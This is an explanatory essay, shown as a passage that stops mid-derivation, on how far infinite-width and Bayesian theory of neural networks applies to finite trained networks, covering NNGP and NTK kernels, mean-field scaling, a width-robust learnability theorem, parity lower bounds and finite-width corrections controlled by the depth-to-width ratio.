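# Limits of applying infinite-width and Bayesian theory to trained neural networks

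## Wide networks, Bayesian learning and the step from theory to practice

Infinite-width theory studies neural networks in the limit where every hidden layer has infinitely many neurons. The Bayesian theory of neural networks replaces training with a random draw from all networks of a given shape, giving more probability to those that fit the data. Theorists often combine the two because together they allow exact calculations that can't be done for an ordinary network. But ordinary networks have finitely many neurons, and an optimizer sets their weights step by step. How much of the theory holds for them is contested, and the answer differs a good deal from one result to the next.

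### Networks and training

A layered network turns a list of d input numbers into an output by passing it through layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers that reach it from the layer below, adds a constant (its bias) and applies a fixed nonlinear function φ. A common choice of φ is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones by zero. With one hidden layer and one output, the whole network is

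f(x) = Σ aᵢ φ(wᵢ·x + bᵢ), with i running from 1 to N,

where wᵢ holds the input weights of neuron i, bᵢ is its bias and aᵢ is its output weight. Learning consists of choosing these numbers, which the single letter θ will stand for.

The width N is the number of neurons in each hidden layer, and the depth L is the number of layers. Two consecutive layers of 1,000 neurons have a million weights between them, so the number of weights grows roughly as the square of the width. Such a network can easily have more weights than its P training examples can determine, in which case many different settings of θ fit the data equally well.

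Before training, the weights are set at random, usually by independent draws from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution with mean zero. A neuron above the first hidden layer adds up N terms, and the sum would grow with N if the weights did not shrink to compensate, so each weight is usually given a typical size of 1/√N. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) point out in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that this is the LeCun initialization rule.

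Gradient descent then improves the weights by computing the slope of the training error with respect to each weight and moving each weight a small step downhill. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates these slopes from a small random batch of examples at each step. Adam, long a default optimizer for language models, also keeps running averages of each weight's slope and squared slope, and uses them to give each weight its own step size. Practitioners often add weight decay, which steadily pulls all weights towards zero.

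### Prior and posterior

The Bayesian account has no path from a starting point to an end point. It begins with the prior, a probability distribution over weights before any data. Bahri, Hanin and colleagues (2023), in *Les Houches Lectures on Deep Learning at Large & Infinite Width*, simply give that name to the distribution of the weights at initialization. Next comes an assumption about the data: each label y is the network's output plus Gaussian noise of variance κ. Under that assumption a miss of size e on one example costs a factor exp(−e²/2κ), and multiplying the factors for all P examples gives the posterior:

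posterior(θ) ∝ prior(θ) × exp( −(1/2κ) × sum of squared training errors ).

The sign ∝ means that one finally divides by a constant so that the probabilities add up to one.

To illustrate the reweighting, suppose there are two training examples, with labels 1 and −1, and only two possible functions. The flat function outputs 0 everywhere and has prior probability 0.9; the steep one outputs exactly 1 and −1 and has prior probability 0.1. The squared errors add up to 2 for the flat function and 0 for the steep one. With κ = 0.5, the exponential factor is e⁻², about 0.135, for the flat function and 1 for the steep one. Multiplying by the priors gives 0.122 and 0.1, or 55% and 45% after normalization, so the two examples reduce the flat function's probability from 90% to 55%. With κ = 0.1 its posterior probability is only 0.04%, and with κ = 10 it is 89%, almost the same as the prior. The number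 κ therefore sets how strongly the posterior favours functions that fit the training set. In the literature, κ is called the ridge, the noise level or the temperature, and a posterior at a chosen temperature is called a tempered or Gibbs posterior.

In a real network the candidates are settings of the weights, and many settings compute the same function. For example, swapping two hidden neurons along with all their weights doesn't change the output. A function's prior probability is the total over every setting that produces it, so functions with many implementations start with higher probability. *Width-Robust Learnability in Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks* (Vaintrob and Hänni, 2026) argues that wide networks generalize well because this weighting gives simple, structured functions more prior probability than complex ones.

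There is a family resemblance to ordinary training. With a Gaussian prior of variance σ² on each weight, the negative logarithm of the posterior is, up to a constant,

(1/2κ) × (sum of squared training errors) + (1/2σ²) × (sum of squared weights).

Gradient descent with weight decay reduces an expression of this form, but a sample from the posterior is generally not at the minimum. A broad region of slightly worse weights can hold far more total probability than the single best setting, because a region's probability depends on its volume as well as its density.

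### Why a wide network becomes Gaussian

In the 1990s Radford Neal, then a doctoral student at the University of Toronto, noticed that the prior over a network's output approaches a Gaussian as the hidden layer grows. At initialization each neuron adds a random term aᵢφ(wᵢ·x + bᵢ) to the output. These terms are independent and identically distributed, with mean zero. If their variance is finite, the central limit theorem implies that their sum, suitably rescaled, approaches a Gaussian whatever the distribution of the individual terms. In the same way, the total of a thousand dice follows a bell curve even though a single die does not.

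In *Statistical Methods for Machine Learning and Data Mining* (2012), a set of lecture slides, Neal plots random functions from a network with one hidden neuron and from a network with 100. He divides the spread of the output weights by the square root of the number of hidden neurons, so it falls from 4 in the first network to 4/√100 in the second. This keeps the overall height of the functions the same.

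The same argument works for several inputs at once. The outputs at any finite list of inputs become jointly Gaussian, and a random function with that property is called a Gaussian process. The kernel K(x, x′) describes it completely by giving how strongly the outputs at x and x′ vary together. For a wide network, the kernel is the product of a typical neuron's activations φ at the two inputs, averaged over its random weights, plus a constant for the bias, so it does not depend on the values of individual weights.

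What this buys is a closed formula for learning. Write K for the P × P table of kernel values between training inputs, k(x) for the list of kernel values between a new input x and the training inputs, I for the identity matrix and y for the list of labels. The average prediction of the posterior at x is

k(x)ᵀ (K + κI)⁻¹ y.

For an infinitely wide network, computing the Bayesian average over weights takes one matrix inversion. For a finite network, the same average is an integral over every weight, which Neal in his slides leaves to sophisticated Markov chain Monte Carlo methods that take long random walks through weight space. Williams (1996), in *Computing with Infinite Networks*, derived explicit kernels for two kinds of hidden unit and noted that, paradoxically, the infinite network may be easier to compute with. Theorists call the infinite-width model the neural network Gaussian process,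 or NNGP.

*Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory*, a blog essay by a former sceptic of the field, describes how later work extended the idea to deep networks and then to training. Around 2017 and 2018, two groups showed that deep random networks also become Gaussian processes. This was followed by the neural tangent kernel (NTK), a fixed kernel that governs gradient descent on an infinitely wide network. At about the same time, several other groups found a different infinite-width limit, in which the hidden layers keep adapting to the data.

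The broader motive for studying the infinite-width limit comes from physics. Simon and colleagues compare the limit to the ideal gas law, which physicists derive for infinitely many particles but which describes a real gas quite accurately. Just as physicists don't need to track each molecule, researchers wouldn't need to track each of a hundred billion weights if the statistics of the whole population of neurons obeyed simple equations. The analogy is a good reason to try the limit, but one still has to check whether a given network behaves as the limit predicts.

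### Four premises

Suppose a theorem establishes some property for infinitely wide networks drawn from the posterior. To conclude that a particular language model, a few thousand neurons wide and trained with Adam, also has the property, we need four premises.

1. The limit taken is the relevant one.
2. Practical widths are close to it.
3. What finite width adds is small and smooth, not a new kind of solution.
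4. Trained networks are distributed like posterior draws.

A network's width can go to infinity in more than one way. Dividing the output by √N, where N is the width, leaves the hidden layers as they were at initialization, while dividing by N lets them change in response to the labels. Vaintrob and Hänni cite proofs that networks with the √N scaling need a super-polynomial number of examples to learn parities (products of some of the input's ±1 coordinates), although small networks can easily compute them. A theorem about what infinitely wide networks cannot learn may therefore apply only to one way of taking the limit.

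How closely a finite network matches infinite-width theory depends on the task and on what one measures. A width of 1,000 may be enough for an easy task but not for a hard one, or enough to predict the average loss but not what a given neuron does.

The third premise looks like a repetition of the second, but it makes a separate claim. Physicists usually repair an idealized theory by adding corrections in powers of a small number, and *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021), a textbook by Daniel Roberts and Sho Yaida, does this with 1/N. Any measured quantity then takes the form

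Q(N) = Q∞ + c₁/N + c₂/N² + …

The textbook calls the strict infinite-width limit, the leading term of the series, a poor model of deep networks because under standard scaling it eliminates the correlations between neurons from which learned representations grow. The correction terms are meant to restore those correlations. However, a contribution of size e^(−cN), for some positive constant c, shrinks faster than every power of 1/N, so all its coefficients in the series are zero. If a network can reach an altogether different solution whose posterior weight has that form, no number of correction terms will reveal it, even though that solution may be the one that matters at finite width on a suitable task.

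The premise that Bayesian theorems most plainly leave open is the one about posterior draws. Vaintrob and Hänni say explicitly that they do not claim arbitrary training algorithms find the posterior. Even people who work on the mathematics disagree about the size of the gap between training and the posterior. In the discussion under *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory*, one commenter expects the posterior probabilities of regions of weight space to govern the statistics of SGD runs to a significant degree, but concedes that the work remains to be done. Another, who was working on a proof with Vaintrob, replies that SGD is "a meaningfully different thing".

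Some arguments don't need all four. The NTK describes gradient descent directly, so a result about it doesn't need the posterior, though it still depends on the limit and the width. An exact Bayesian calculation at N = 500 needs no limit, but applying it to a trained network depends entirely on whether training resembles sampling.

### Vaintrob's caution, and the case for the limit

Dmitry Vaintrob works at Principles of Intelligence, a research organization formerly called PIBBSS. Roughly, his theorem with Kaarel Hänni is that infinite width neither adds to nor takes away from what a Bayesian network can learn from a reasonable amount of data, provided that the output is divided by N. When he presented it in 2026, he warned against drawing immediate lessons about real networks from it, such as that more regularization always improves generalization. He wrote that empirical models are not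 close to the infinite-width limit. When the analysis is extended to realistic widths, new phenomena appear, including extra regularization that arises when parts of a network compete for the same resources, and separate solutions of the exponentially small kind. He would also treat Bayesian results with caution because SGD or Adam trains real models dynamically, though he noted that much of the analysis also applies to SGD and that researchers believe it extends to Adam.

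*Mean field sequence*, a series of explanatory posts by Vaintrob and Lauren Greenspan, argues that it makes no sense to ask which infinite-width regime real models are in. The rigorous results apply when the width is enormous compared with the training data, and no real model is that wide. However, particular mechanisms do persist from infinite networks to finite ones, some resembling one limit and some the other.

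Vaintrob gives two reasons to study the infinite-width limit. First, the theorem points to a notion of inductive bias (a learner's preference for some functions over others) that does not depend on width, which could lead to clearer accounts of how data, network size and generalization are related. The second reason concerns interpretability, the study of what happens inside a trained network. If the simpler circuits of the infinite network are enough to capture whatever regularities a finite network captures, and if two good predictors of the same data tend to find similar patterns, then we may learn about the finite network by studying the infinite one.

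The reasons are not equally strong. The first rests largely on the theorem, within its Bayesian setting. The second also needs a conjecture, because two networks can compute the same function by different internal mechanisms, and a theorem about which functions are learnable does not establish which mechanisms they use. Vaintrob presents this conjecture as a hope backed by heuristics. *Mean field sequence* argues more modestly that every interpretation of a network compares it with some idealized model that people understand, so it is useful to have a range of solvable idealizations even if none fits exactly.

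Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023) conclude in *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales* that infinite-width networks are good models for studying deep learning if they are scaled so that their hidden layers adapt during training. They trained networks of many widths under this scaling and compared them throughout. On an easy image task, networks only 128 channels wide behaved much like far wider ones for a full pass through five million images. A language model trained on the Wikitext-103 text collection needed a width of around 4,000 to behave like wider ones, well below GPT-3's 12,288. On harder tasks, the agreement between widths held early in training and then slowly broke down. They used the widest network they trained as a stand-in for the infinite one.

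This conflicts with Vaintrob's caution less than it seems to. Vyas and colleagues compared trained networks with each other, so their result neither assumes nor supports any claim about posteriors. They measured losses, predictions and statistics over whole layers. If a few neurons had each specialized in a separate feature, a layer-wide histogram would barely show it, yet those neurons could be all that matters to someone trying to work out the mechanism from the weights.

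## The different infinite-width limits and what each proves

Whether a theorem comes from the relevant limit depends on how one scales the output with N. With one hidden layer, a single exponent γ covers the options:

f(x) = N^(−(1+γ)/2) × Σ aᵢ φ(wᵢ·x + bᵢ), where each aᵢ has prior variance 1.

Standard scaling uses a factor of 1/√N and corresponds to γ = 0, while mean-field scaling uses 1/N and corresponds to γ = 1. In the deep mean-field networks that Vaintrob and Hänni analyse, only the output uses 1/N, and the hidden layers still use 1/√N.

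A rough estimate shows why the exponent matters. Suppose training raises the network's output at one input from 0 to about 1 by shifting every output weight by δ in the direction that helps. Together, the N shifts change the output by about N × δ × N^(−(1+γ)/2), so δ has to be about N^(−(1−γ)/2). With 10,000 neurons, δ is about 0.01 at γ = 0, which is negligible for weights of typical size 1, but at γ = 1 it is about as large as the weights themselves.

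The hidden weights obey the same arithmetic, and for one hidden layer we can check it exactly. Let the ridge shrink with the output, κ = κ₀/N^γ. (If κ stayed fixed while γ was positive, the prior cost of producing a large enough output would grow with N, the reward for fitting the data would not, and the posterior would settle near the zero function.) Now fix the hidden weights, and let K_w be the P × P table whose entries average φ(wᵢ·x + bᵢ) φ(wᵢ·x′ + bᵢ) over the N neurons. Averaging over the output weights is then an ordinary Gaussian integral, and it leaves this posterior for the hidden weights alone:

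posterior(w) ∝ prior(w) × det(K_w + κ₀I)^(−1/2) × exp( −(N^γ/2) yᵀ(K_w + κ₀I)⁻¹y ).

The labels y appear only in the last factor. Its exponent has size about N^γ and depends equally on N neurons, so the labels change the log-probability of any one neuron's weights by about N^(γ−1). For every γ below 1, this change goes to zero as N grows, as does the determinant's effect on a single neuron. Each neuron therefore keeps its prior distribution, which is why hidden layers freeze. At γ = 1, the labels' effect on each neuron stays the same size as N grows.

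The results above all keep P fixed while N grows. *Lecture notes* (Helias, Lindner and colleagues, 2026) derives feature learning from a different limit, in which P and N go to infinity in proportion.

### Below γ = 1: two fixed kernels

The NNGP kernel takes a few lines to derive. Give each input weight prior variance 1/d and each bias variance 1. Over random draws of the weights, the numbers w·x + b and w·x′ + b that a neuron receives at two inputs are jointly Gaussian with covariance C(x, x′) = x·x′/d + 1. To find the covariance of the outputs, multiply f(x) by f(x′) and average over the prior. The product has N² terms, but aᵢ and aⱼ are independent with mean zero, so every term with i ≠ j averages to zero. The remaining N terms are all alike, and standard scaling divides their sum by N. Hence

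K(x, x′) = E[ φ(u) φ(v) ], with u and v jointly Gaussian and covariance C.

In a deeper network, the neurons of the next layer receive Gaussian inputs with covariance K(x, x′) + 1, so the same step repeats for each layer. For example, in a ReLU network with no biases and inputs whose coordinates are all ±1, the kernel is 0.5 for identical inputs, 1/(2π) ≈ 0.16 for inputs that agree in exactly half their coordinates, and 0 for opposite inputs. The recursion never uses the labels, so an infinitely wide network under standard scaling represents its inputs in the same way whether it is learning to tell cats from dogs or to fit random labels.

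Gradient descent leads to a different fixed kernel. *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* (2019) starts from the first-order approximation of the network around its initial weights θ₀:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀)·(θ − θ₀),

where ∇f is the list of slopes of the output with respect to every weight. The neural tangent kernel is the product of two such lists, Θ(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀)·∇f(x′; θ₀). If the approximation holds, gradient descent on the squared error in very small steps has an exact solution at every time t:

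fₜ(x) = f₀(x) + Θ(x)ᵀ Θ⁻¹ (I − e^(−Θt)) (y − f₀).

Here f₀(x) is the initial output at x, f₀ alone lists the initial outputs on the training inputs, and Θ(x) lists the kernel values between x and those inputs. The approximation provably becomes exact as the width grows if the learning rate is below a threshold and no eigenvalue of Θ is zero.

A wide network can fit its labels while its weights hardly move. Under standard scaling, the slope of the output with respect to one output weight is about 1/√N, so training moves that weight by about 1/√N. Each move changes the output by about 1/N, and N of them add up to a change of order 1. The hidden weights and the activations of the hidden neurons move just as little.

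*Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* shows that if one trains only the output layer, Θ reduces to the NNGP kernel, and training from random starting points produces draws from the NNGP posterior. If one trains all the layers, the outputs still follow a Gaussian process, but in general it is not the posterior of any probabilistic model. (An exception is a network with the identity as its activation and no biases, where Θ is proportional to the NNGP kernel.) So even at infinite width under standard scaling, a theorem about posterior draws doesn't automatically apply to networks trained by gradient descent.

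### Why fixed kernels fail on parities

A parity on k of the d input coordinates depends only on the sum of those k coordinates. The sum has k + 1 possible values, and the parity flips between each value and the next, so a network needs only about k step-like neurons applied to that sum.

Vaintrob and Hänni cite a super-polynomial complexity for kernel methods, which a counting argument explains. After training on P examples, a kernel method predicts with a weighted sum of P functions, K(·, x₁) to K(·, x_P). The training inputs determine these functions, and the labels affect only the weights. The prediction must therefore lie in the P-dimensional space that the functions span, whatever the target is.

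There are C(d, k) parities on k coordinates (the number of ways to choose k things from d), and over the uniform distribution on inputs they are mutually perpendicular functions of length 1. A P-dimensional space can't lie close to many perpendicular directions at once: the squared lengths of their projections onto it add up to at most P. The mean squared error, averaged over all parities of size k, is therefore at least

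1 − P / C(d, k),

and predicting zero everywhere already achieves an error of 1. The prior treats all input coordinates alike, so with random training inputs no parity of size k is easier than another, and the bound holds for each of them.

For parities of k = 15 out of d = 30 coordinates, C(d, k) is about 155 million. A fixed kernel needs at least 78 million examples to reach half the error of always predicting zero, even though a network with about sixteen hidden neurons can compute the target exactly. C(d, k) grows almost as fast as 2^d when k is half of d, but only like d^k when k is fixed. For parities of three coordinates out of 30, it is 4,060. The lower bound on the number of examples is therefore super-polynomial in d only when k grows with d.

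The bound also applies to the NTK (ignoring the random initial function, which contains no information about the target), because the NTK doesn't depend on the labels either. *Mean field sequence* mentions a second family, the ladder polynomials, which SGD is known to learn even though kernel methods need exponentially many examples. The kernel limit is the wrong model of a trained network on such targets, but not on all targets, since a fixed kernel is enough to learn the MNIST handwritten digits.

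### At γ = 1: each neuron and its background

At γ = 1 the labels influence every neuron, and the exact posterior above shows how. Its exponent contains N times a function of K_w, and K_w is an average over all the neurons. Changing a single neuron alters K_w by about 1/N, so it alters the exponent by an amount of order 1. Working this out to leading order gives three equations that have to hold together:

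p(w) ∝ prior(w) × exp( ½ ( Σ rⱼ φ(w·xⱼ + b) )² ), with j running over the training examples,

r = (K + κ₀I)⁻¹ y,

K(x, x′) = the average of φ(w·x + b) φ(w·x′ + b) over neurons drawn from p.

The list r is the network's remaining errors on the training examples, divided by κ₀. The first equation makes neurons more common than in the prior if their activations line up with those errors, positively or negatively. The third equation gives K from all the neurons together. K determines r, and r determines how common each kind of neuron is. A solution is a distribution p that this loop returns unchanged, and physicists call it self-consistent. *Mean field sequence* compares it to a market price, which each buyer or seller takes as given even though their choices together set it.

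The series also tests the loop experimentally. Vaintrob and Greenspan trained a wide network with one hidden layer on a target with two input coordinates, so each neuron's input weights are a point in the plane. After training, the points formed a cloverleaf instead of a round Gaussian cloud. Vaintrob and Greenspan then froze this network as a background and trained 2,048 new neurons against it, each alone and from its own random start. Together, the new neurons formed the same cloverleaf, and the network built from them had a very similar loss. When they used a different background, closer to a Gaussian process, the new neurons did not reproduce it. This is about the easiest case one could choose, with unlimited data and a single hidden layer, and they compared the clouds by eye. The experiment does show neurons reproducing their background, as the loop requires, in a network trained by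 gradient methods without posterior sampling.

Lauditi, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2025) derive the corresponding equations for deep networks in *Adaptive kernel predictors from feature-learning infinite limits of neural networks*. The probability of a set of layer kernels takes the form e^(−N×S), where S is a function of those kernels, so for large N only a stationary point of S matters. For squared error, the average prediction has the same formula as for the NNGP, k(x)ᵀ(K + ridge)⁻¹y, except that K now depends on the labels. Because of this dependence, the space that contains the prediction can shift towards the target, so the counting argument about parities no longer holds.

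Mean-field scaling still leaves open whether to take the infinite-time or the infinite-width limit first. Lauditi and colleagues get the Bayesian kernel by running noisy training for infinite time before sending the width N to infinity. If they instead send N to infinity first and train without noise but with weight decay until the network stops changing, they get another label-dependent kernel, an adapted version of the NTK. The second result fails without weight decay. For example, in a network of width 5,000 trained on 300 photographs from two classes, the final prediction was not a kernel prediction.

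In mean-field theory, neurons are independent only once the background is given, so they can still cooperate on a computation. For a single hidden layer the equations have one solution, because the underlying optimization problem is convex. Deeper networks may have several, which Vaintrob and Hänni call vacua, and the infinite-width posterior is then a mixture of them. Suppose there are two equally likely vacua, and that neurons in the first read the left half of the input while neurons in the second read the right half. We can then learn which half all the neurons in a sampled network read by looking at just one, so they are far from independent, but they are independent given the vacuum.

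The background can contain a lot of structure. In a network that has learned a Boolean circuit, Vaintrob pictures each neuron as belonging to one of finitely many types, one for each gate in its layer, and the weight between two neurons as depending only on their types. Each type has infinitely many neurons, but the pattern of connections between types still encodes the circuit.

### Reduced entropy and the width-robust theorem

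The mean-field limit can represent more than a fixed kernel can, so its infinitely many adaptable neurons might be able to learn things that no network of reasonable size could. Vaintrob and Hänni aim to rule this out for Bayesian networks at γ = 1.

Their measure of difficulty is the prior probability of getting the target right. Draw a network of width N from the prior, and ask how likely it is that its mean squared error on the target y, averaged over all 2^d inputs, is at most ε. Under mean-field scaling this probability falls off roughly like e^(−N×s). The rate s is the reduced entropy:

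s(y, ε) = lim sup of −(1/N) log Prob( error ≤ ε ), as N → ∞.

The reduced entropy s is measured per neuron and does not depend on the width. If s = 5, the probability is about e^(−5,000) at width 1,000 and e^(−10,000) at width 2,000. Every target has a finite reduced entropy, since some network can memorize all 2^d answers, but for an arbitrary target the bound is polynomial in 2^d. The targets of interest are those whose reduced entropy is at most some fixed power of d.

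The theorem concerns a family of targets, one for each d, and networks of a fixed depth. "Polynomial" means at most a fixed power of d, and "learns" means that the expected test error of a posterior draw becomes small. The following are then equivalent:

1. The infinitely wide Bayesian network learns the targets from polynomially many examples.
2. A Bayesian network of some polynomial width learns them from polynomially many examples.
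3. Some network of polynomial width, with weights of polynomial size, computes the targets to small error.
4. The reduced entropy of the targets is polynomial.

Parities meet the third condition, so the infinitely wide mean-field network learns them from polynomially many examples. The kernel methods failed because of the scaling, and infinite width as such was not to blame. (Whether gradient descent finds parities in reasonable time is a separate matter.)

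### Cloning and subsampling

One half of the proof turns a small network into a wide one. Take a hidden layer with two neurons whose activations are z₁ and z₂, feeding two neurons in the next layer through the weights w₁₁, w₁₂, w₂₁ and w₂₂. Neuron 1 of the next layer receives (w₁₁z₁ + w₁₂z₂)/√2. Now copy every neuron once, so that each layer has width four, and replace each weight by a 2 × 2 block of copies divided by √2:

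| | z₁ | z₁ | z₂ | z₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neuron 1 | w₁₁/√2 | w₁₁/√2 | w₁₂/√2 | w₁₂/√2 |
| its copy | w₁₁/√2 | w₁₁/√2 | w₁₂/√2 | w₁₂/√2 |
| neuron 2 | w₂₁/√2 | w₂₁/√2 | w₂₂/√2 | w₂₂/√2 |
| its copy | w₂₁/√2 | w₂₁/√2 | w₂₂/√2 | w₂₂/√2 |

The layer now has width four, so the network divides the sum by √4. Neuron 1 receives (2w₁₁z₁ + 2w₁₂z₂)/(√2 × 2), which is what it received before. With m copies of each neuron, dividing the weights by √m makes the wide network compute the same function for every m.

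An exact clone has prior probability zero, so the proof allows a small tolerance. If the original network has width M, only about M + d + 1 numbers per neuron of the wide network have to be nearly right: the sum of the neuron's weights from each group of copies, its first-layer weights and its output weight. Its other weights can stay random because they respond only to the tiny differences between copies within a group. Requiring a number to be nearly right lowers the log-probability by a finite amount (about 5 units for a standard Gaussian weight to be within 0.01 of 1), so the total decrease per neuron is polynomial in M and d. If a small network computes the target, the reduced entropy is therefore small.

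The other half of the proof starts with an infinitely wide solution of low reduced entropy and extracts a small network from it. The natural way to do this is to sample a manageable number of neurons, but this is difficult because training has shaped the distribution of neurons, and what they learned might be spread over a vast number of directions.

To deal with this, Vaintrob and Hänni split each layer's kernel into its eigenvectors, the independent directions along which activations vary. With bounded activations, the eigenvalues add up to at most 1, so at most 100 can be 0.01 or larger. The directions whose eigenvalues are above such a cutoff λ₀ are the active ones, and they carry what the network learned from the data. The small network reproduces the active part of each neuron from averages over N₀ sampled neurons, with an error that shrinks like 1/√N₀.

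The lazy directions below the cutoff stay close to the prior, so the construction replaces the lazy part with fresh random noise drawn from the prior. Setting that part to zero would change the average output, because φ is nonlinear and the average of φ(a + noise) differs from φ(a). For example, a step-like neuron slightly above its threshold is always on without noise but only usually on with it. A lemma shows that the replacement changes any average over a few inputs by at most a constant times √λ₀, because the loss hardly changes the distribution along those directions.

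The small network agrees with the infinite one to within a chosen tolerance on every input at once. The chance of a large error on any one input falls exponentially with N₀, so covering all 2^d inputs multiplies the required width only by a factor of about d.

A standard counting argument then shows that polynomially many examples are enough for learning. There are few enough essentially different small networks that, with this many examples, training error is close to test error for all of them simultaneously. One of these networks closely approximates the infinite network, so the infinite network's training error is also close to its test error. According to Vaintrob and Hänni, the argument is easier at γ > 1 because the lazy part drops below the accuracy threshold and can be discarded. They leave that case to a companion paper.

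### What "width-robust" licenses

The theorem's most serious restriction is depth. The bounds are polynomial for a fixed number of layers L, but the exponents grow in proportion to L. For example, if a bound had the form d^(2L), then with d = 100 it would be a trillion at three layers and 10^120 at thirty. In practice, such a bound is informative only for shallow networks.

Activations must be bounded, which excludes the ordinary ReLU but allows one capped at a maximum value. This restriction matters because it also limits how much a single neuron can do by itself. Inputs are drawn uniformly from the Boolean cube, the set of all strings of d values ±1, whereas images and text are far from uniform. The accuracy thresholds, widths and numbers of examples all have polynomial slack, and Vaintrob and Hänni do not claim that the constants are practical. It is still an open question whether training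 resembles posterior sampling.

Within these limits, the theorem implies that if the infinitely wide mean-field posterior learns a family of targets from polynomially many examples, then networks of polynomial width can compute those targets, and a Bayesian network of some polynomial width can learn them too. It follows that if no polynomial-width network of the given depth can compute the targets, the infinitely wide posterior cannot learn them from polynomially many examples either.

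The inference is not quantitative. One width could need d² examples and another d⁵, which for d = 100 means ten thousand and ten billion, and both would count as successes under the theorem. So the inference doesn't show that a network 4,000 neurons wide will match the infinite one on a given training set. It also doesn't cover every network that is wider than polynomial but still finite. In those networks the averages over neurons fluctuate, and controlling the fluctuations on all 2^d inputs requires a further assumption, which the companion paper is meant to establish.

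Even the match on every input is weak evidence about mechanisms, because the small network that achieves it was constructed rather than sampled from the posterior. A posterior sample of the same width could reach equally low error with a different arrangement of neurons.

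## Corrections at finite width and the ratios that control them

We can't use the width-robust theorem to decide whether a network of width 1,000 is close to an infinite one, because the theorem has too much polynomial slack. We have to calculate how the finite network differs from the infinite one. The prior under standard scaling is the easiest place to start, because there the infinite network's output is exactly Gaussian and one number can measure how far a finite network's output is from Gaussian.

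The excess kurtosis of the output f at a fixed input is E[f⁴]/E[f²]² − 3, where E averages over the prior. It is 0 for a Gaussian and positive for a distribution with heavier tails. The Laplace distribution, which has exponential tails, has an excess kurtosis of 3.

### One hidden layer

Take a ReLU network with one hidden layer, no biases and Gaussian output weights of variance 1. If we hold the hidden layer fixed, the output is a sum of fixed numbers with Gaussian coefficients, so it is exactly Gaussian at any width. Its variance is

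V = (1/N) Σ φ(zᵢ)²,

where zᵢ is the number that neuron i receives. The full prior mixes these Gaussians over all random hidden layers, and it fails to be Gaussian only because V differs from one hidden layer to the next. A Gaussian of variance V has fourth moment 3V², so E[f⁴] = 3E[V²] and E[f²] = E[V]. Hence

excess kurtosis = 3 × Var(V) / E[V]².

Let zᵢ have variance c. The ReLU sets negative inputs to zero, so φ(zᵢ)² has mean c/2 and φ(zᵢ)⁴ has mean 3c²/2. The variance of φ(zᵢ)² is then 3c²/2 − c²/4 = 5c²/4, which is five times the square of its mean. V averages N independent terms φ(zᵢ)², so its relative variance is 5/N and the excess kurtosis is exactly 15/N.

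At N = 1,000 that is 0.015. Estimating it with a standard error that small would require over 100,000 random networks. By this measure, a shallow network of ordinary width is very close to the infinite-width limit.

### Depth over width

Now stack L hidden layers and give each weight above the first layer a variance of 2/N. The 2 makes up for the half that the ReLU discards, so the typical size of the signal stays the same from layer to layer. Doubling the input of a ReLU doubles its output, so each layer simply multiplies V by a factor

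(1/N) Σ 2φ(gᵢ)², with each gᵢ a standard Gaussian.

The factors for different layers are independent, and each has mean 1 and variance 5/N. Multiplying L of them gives E[V²]/E[V]² = (1 + 5/N)^L, and therefore

excess kurtosis = 3((1 + 5/N)^L − 1).

| Width N | Depth L | L/N | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.015 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.1 | 1.9 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.01 | 0.15 |
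| 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.1 | 1.9 |

The two networks with L/N = 0.1 are equally far from Gaussian, although one is ten times as wide as the other. For large N the formula approaches 3(e^(5L/N) − 1), which depends only on the ratio of depth to width. So we can't tell whether 1,000 neurons is wide enough without knowing the depth.

Bahri and colleagues derive the first-order correction for general activations. In their recursion, each layer passes on the noise from the previous layer and adds new noise of order 1/N. Over L layers, this gives an excess kurtosis of 15L/N for ReLU and about 2L/N for tanh. At L/N = 0.1, the first-order value for ReLU is 1.5, already noticeably below the exact value of 1.9.

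They also show that the same quantity measures how much neurons depend on each other. All the neurons in a layer share one V, so if one of them receives an unusually large number, the others probably do too. The correlation between the squares of the numbers that two neurons receive is about 0.0025 after one hidden layer of width 1,000, and about 0.16 after a hundred such layers.

Since log V is a sum of L independent terms, V is approximately log-normal when the network is deep. Boris Hanin and Mihai Nica proved similar results for linear networks whose depth and width grow together, as Hanin and Jiang (2026) recount in *Bayesian Inference with Shaped Deep Non-linear MLPs*. For a ReLU network with width N = 1,000 and depth L = 100, about two thirds of random draws have V between 0.38 and 1.6 times the mean, whereas every draw from a Gaussian process would have the same V.

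Under standard scaling, L/N also controls how much the hidden layers learn. According to Bahri and colleagues, one step of gradient descent changes the NTK by a relative amount proportional to L/N, and the trained network differs from the NTK prediction by a term of order L/N. A deeper network of the same width therefore has more feature learning, but it also varies more between random initializations. An appendix of *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* looks for the best ratio of depth to width.

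These formulas describe a plain stack of layers. Many modern networks have residual connections, which add each layer's output to its input. *Dynamics of finite width Kernel and prediction fluctuations* (Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2024) reports that if each addition is small enough, the leading fluctuations approach a finite limit as the number of layers grows. L/N therefore overstates how much the fluctuations in these networks grow with depth.

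### From the prior to the prediction

*Predicting the Outputs of Finite Deep Neural Networks Trained with Noisy Gradients* (Naveh, Ben David and colleagues, 2021) calculates the leading change that a non-Gaussian prior makes to a network's predictions under Langevin training. This is gradient descent with weight decay and added noise. The paper describes the prior by its cumulants, which generalize the variance. For a Gaussian, all cumulants beyond the second are zero. The output is a sum of N terms of size 1/√N, so its cumulant of order 2r has size N × N^(−r) = 1/N^(r−1). Only the fourth cumulant contributes at order 1/N. It equals U/N, where U is a function of four inputs, just as the kernel K is a function of two.

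Naveh and Ringel, in *A self-consistent theory of Gaussian Processes captures feature learning effects*, put the correction in a form that is easier to read. When the training set is large, the fourth cumulant produces a shift

Δ(x) = (1/6N) Σ U(x, xᵢ, xⱼ, xₖ) rᵢ rⱼ rₖ, with i, j and k running over the training examples,

where r again lists the remaining training errors divided by the ridge. The average prediction is then Δ(x) plus an ordinary kernel prediction fitted to the labels minus the shift:

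Δ(x) + k(x)ᵀ (K + κI)⁻¹ (y − Δ).

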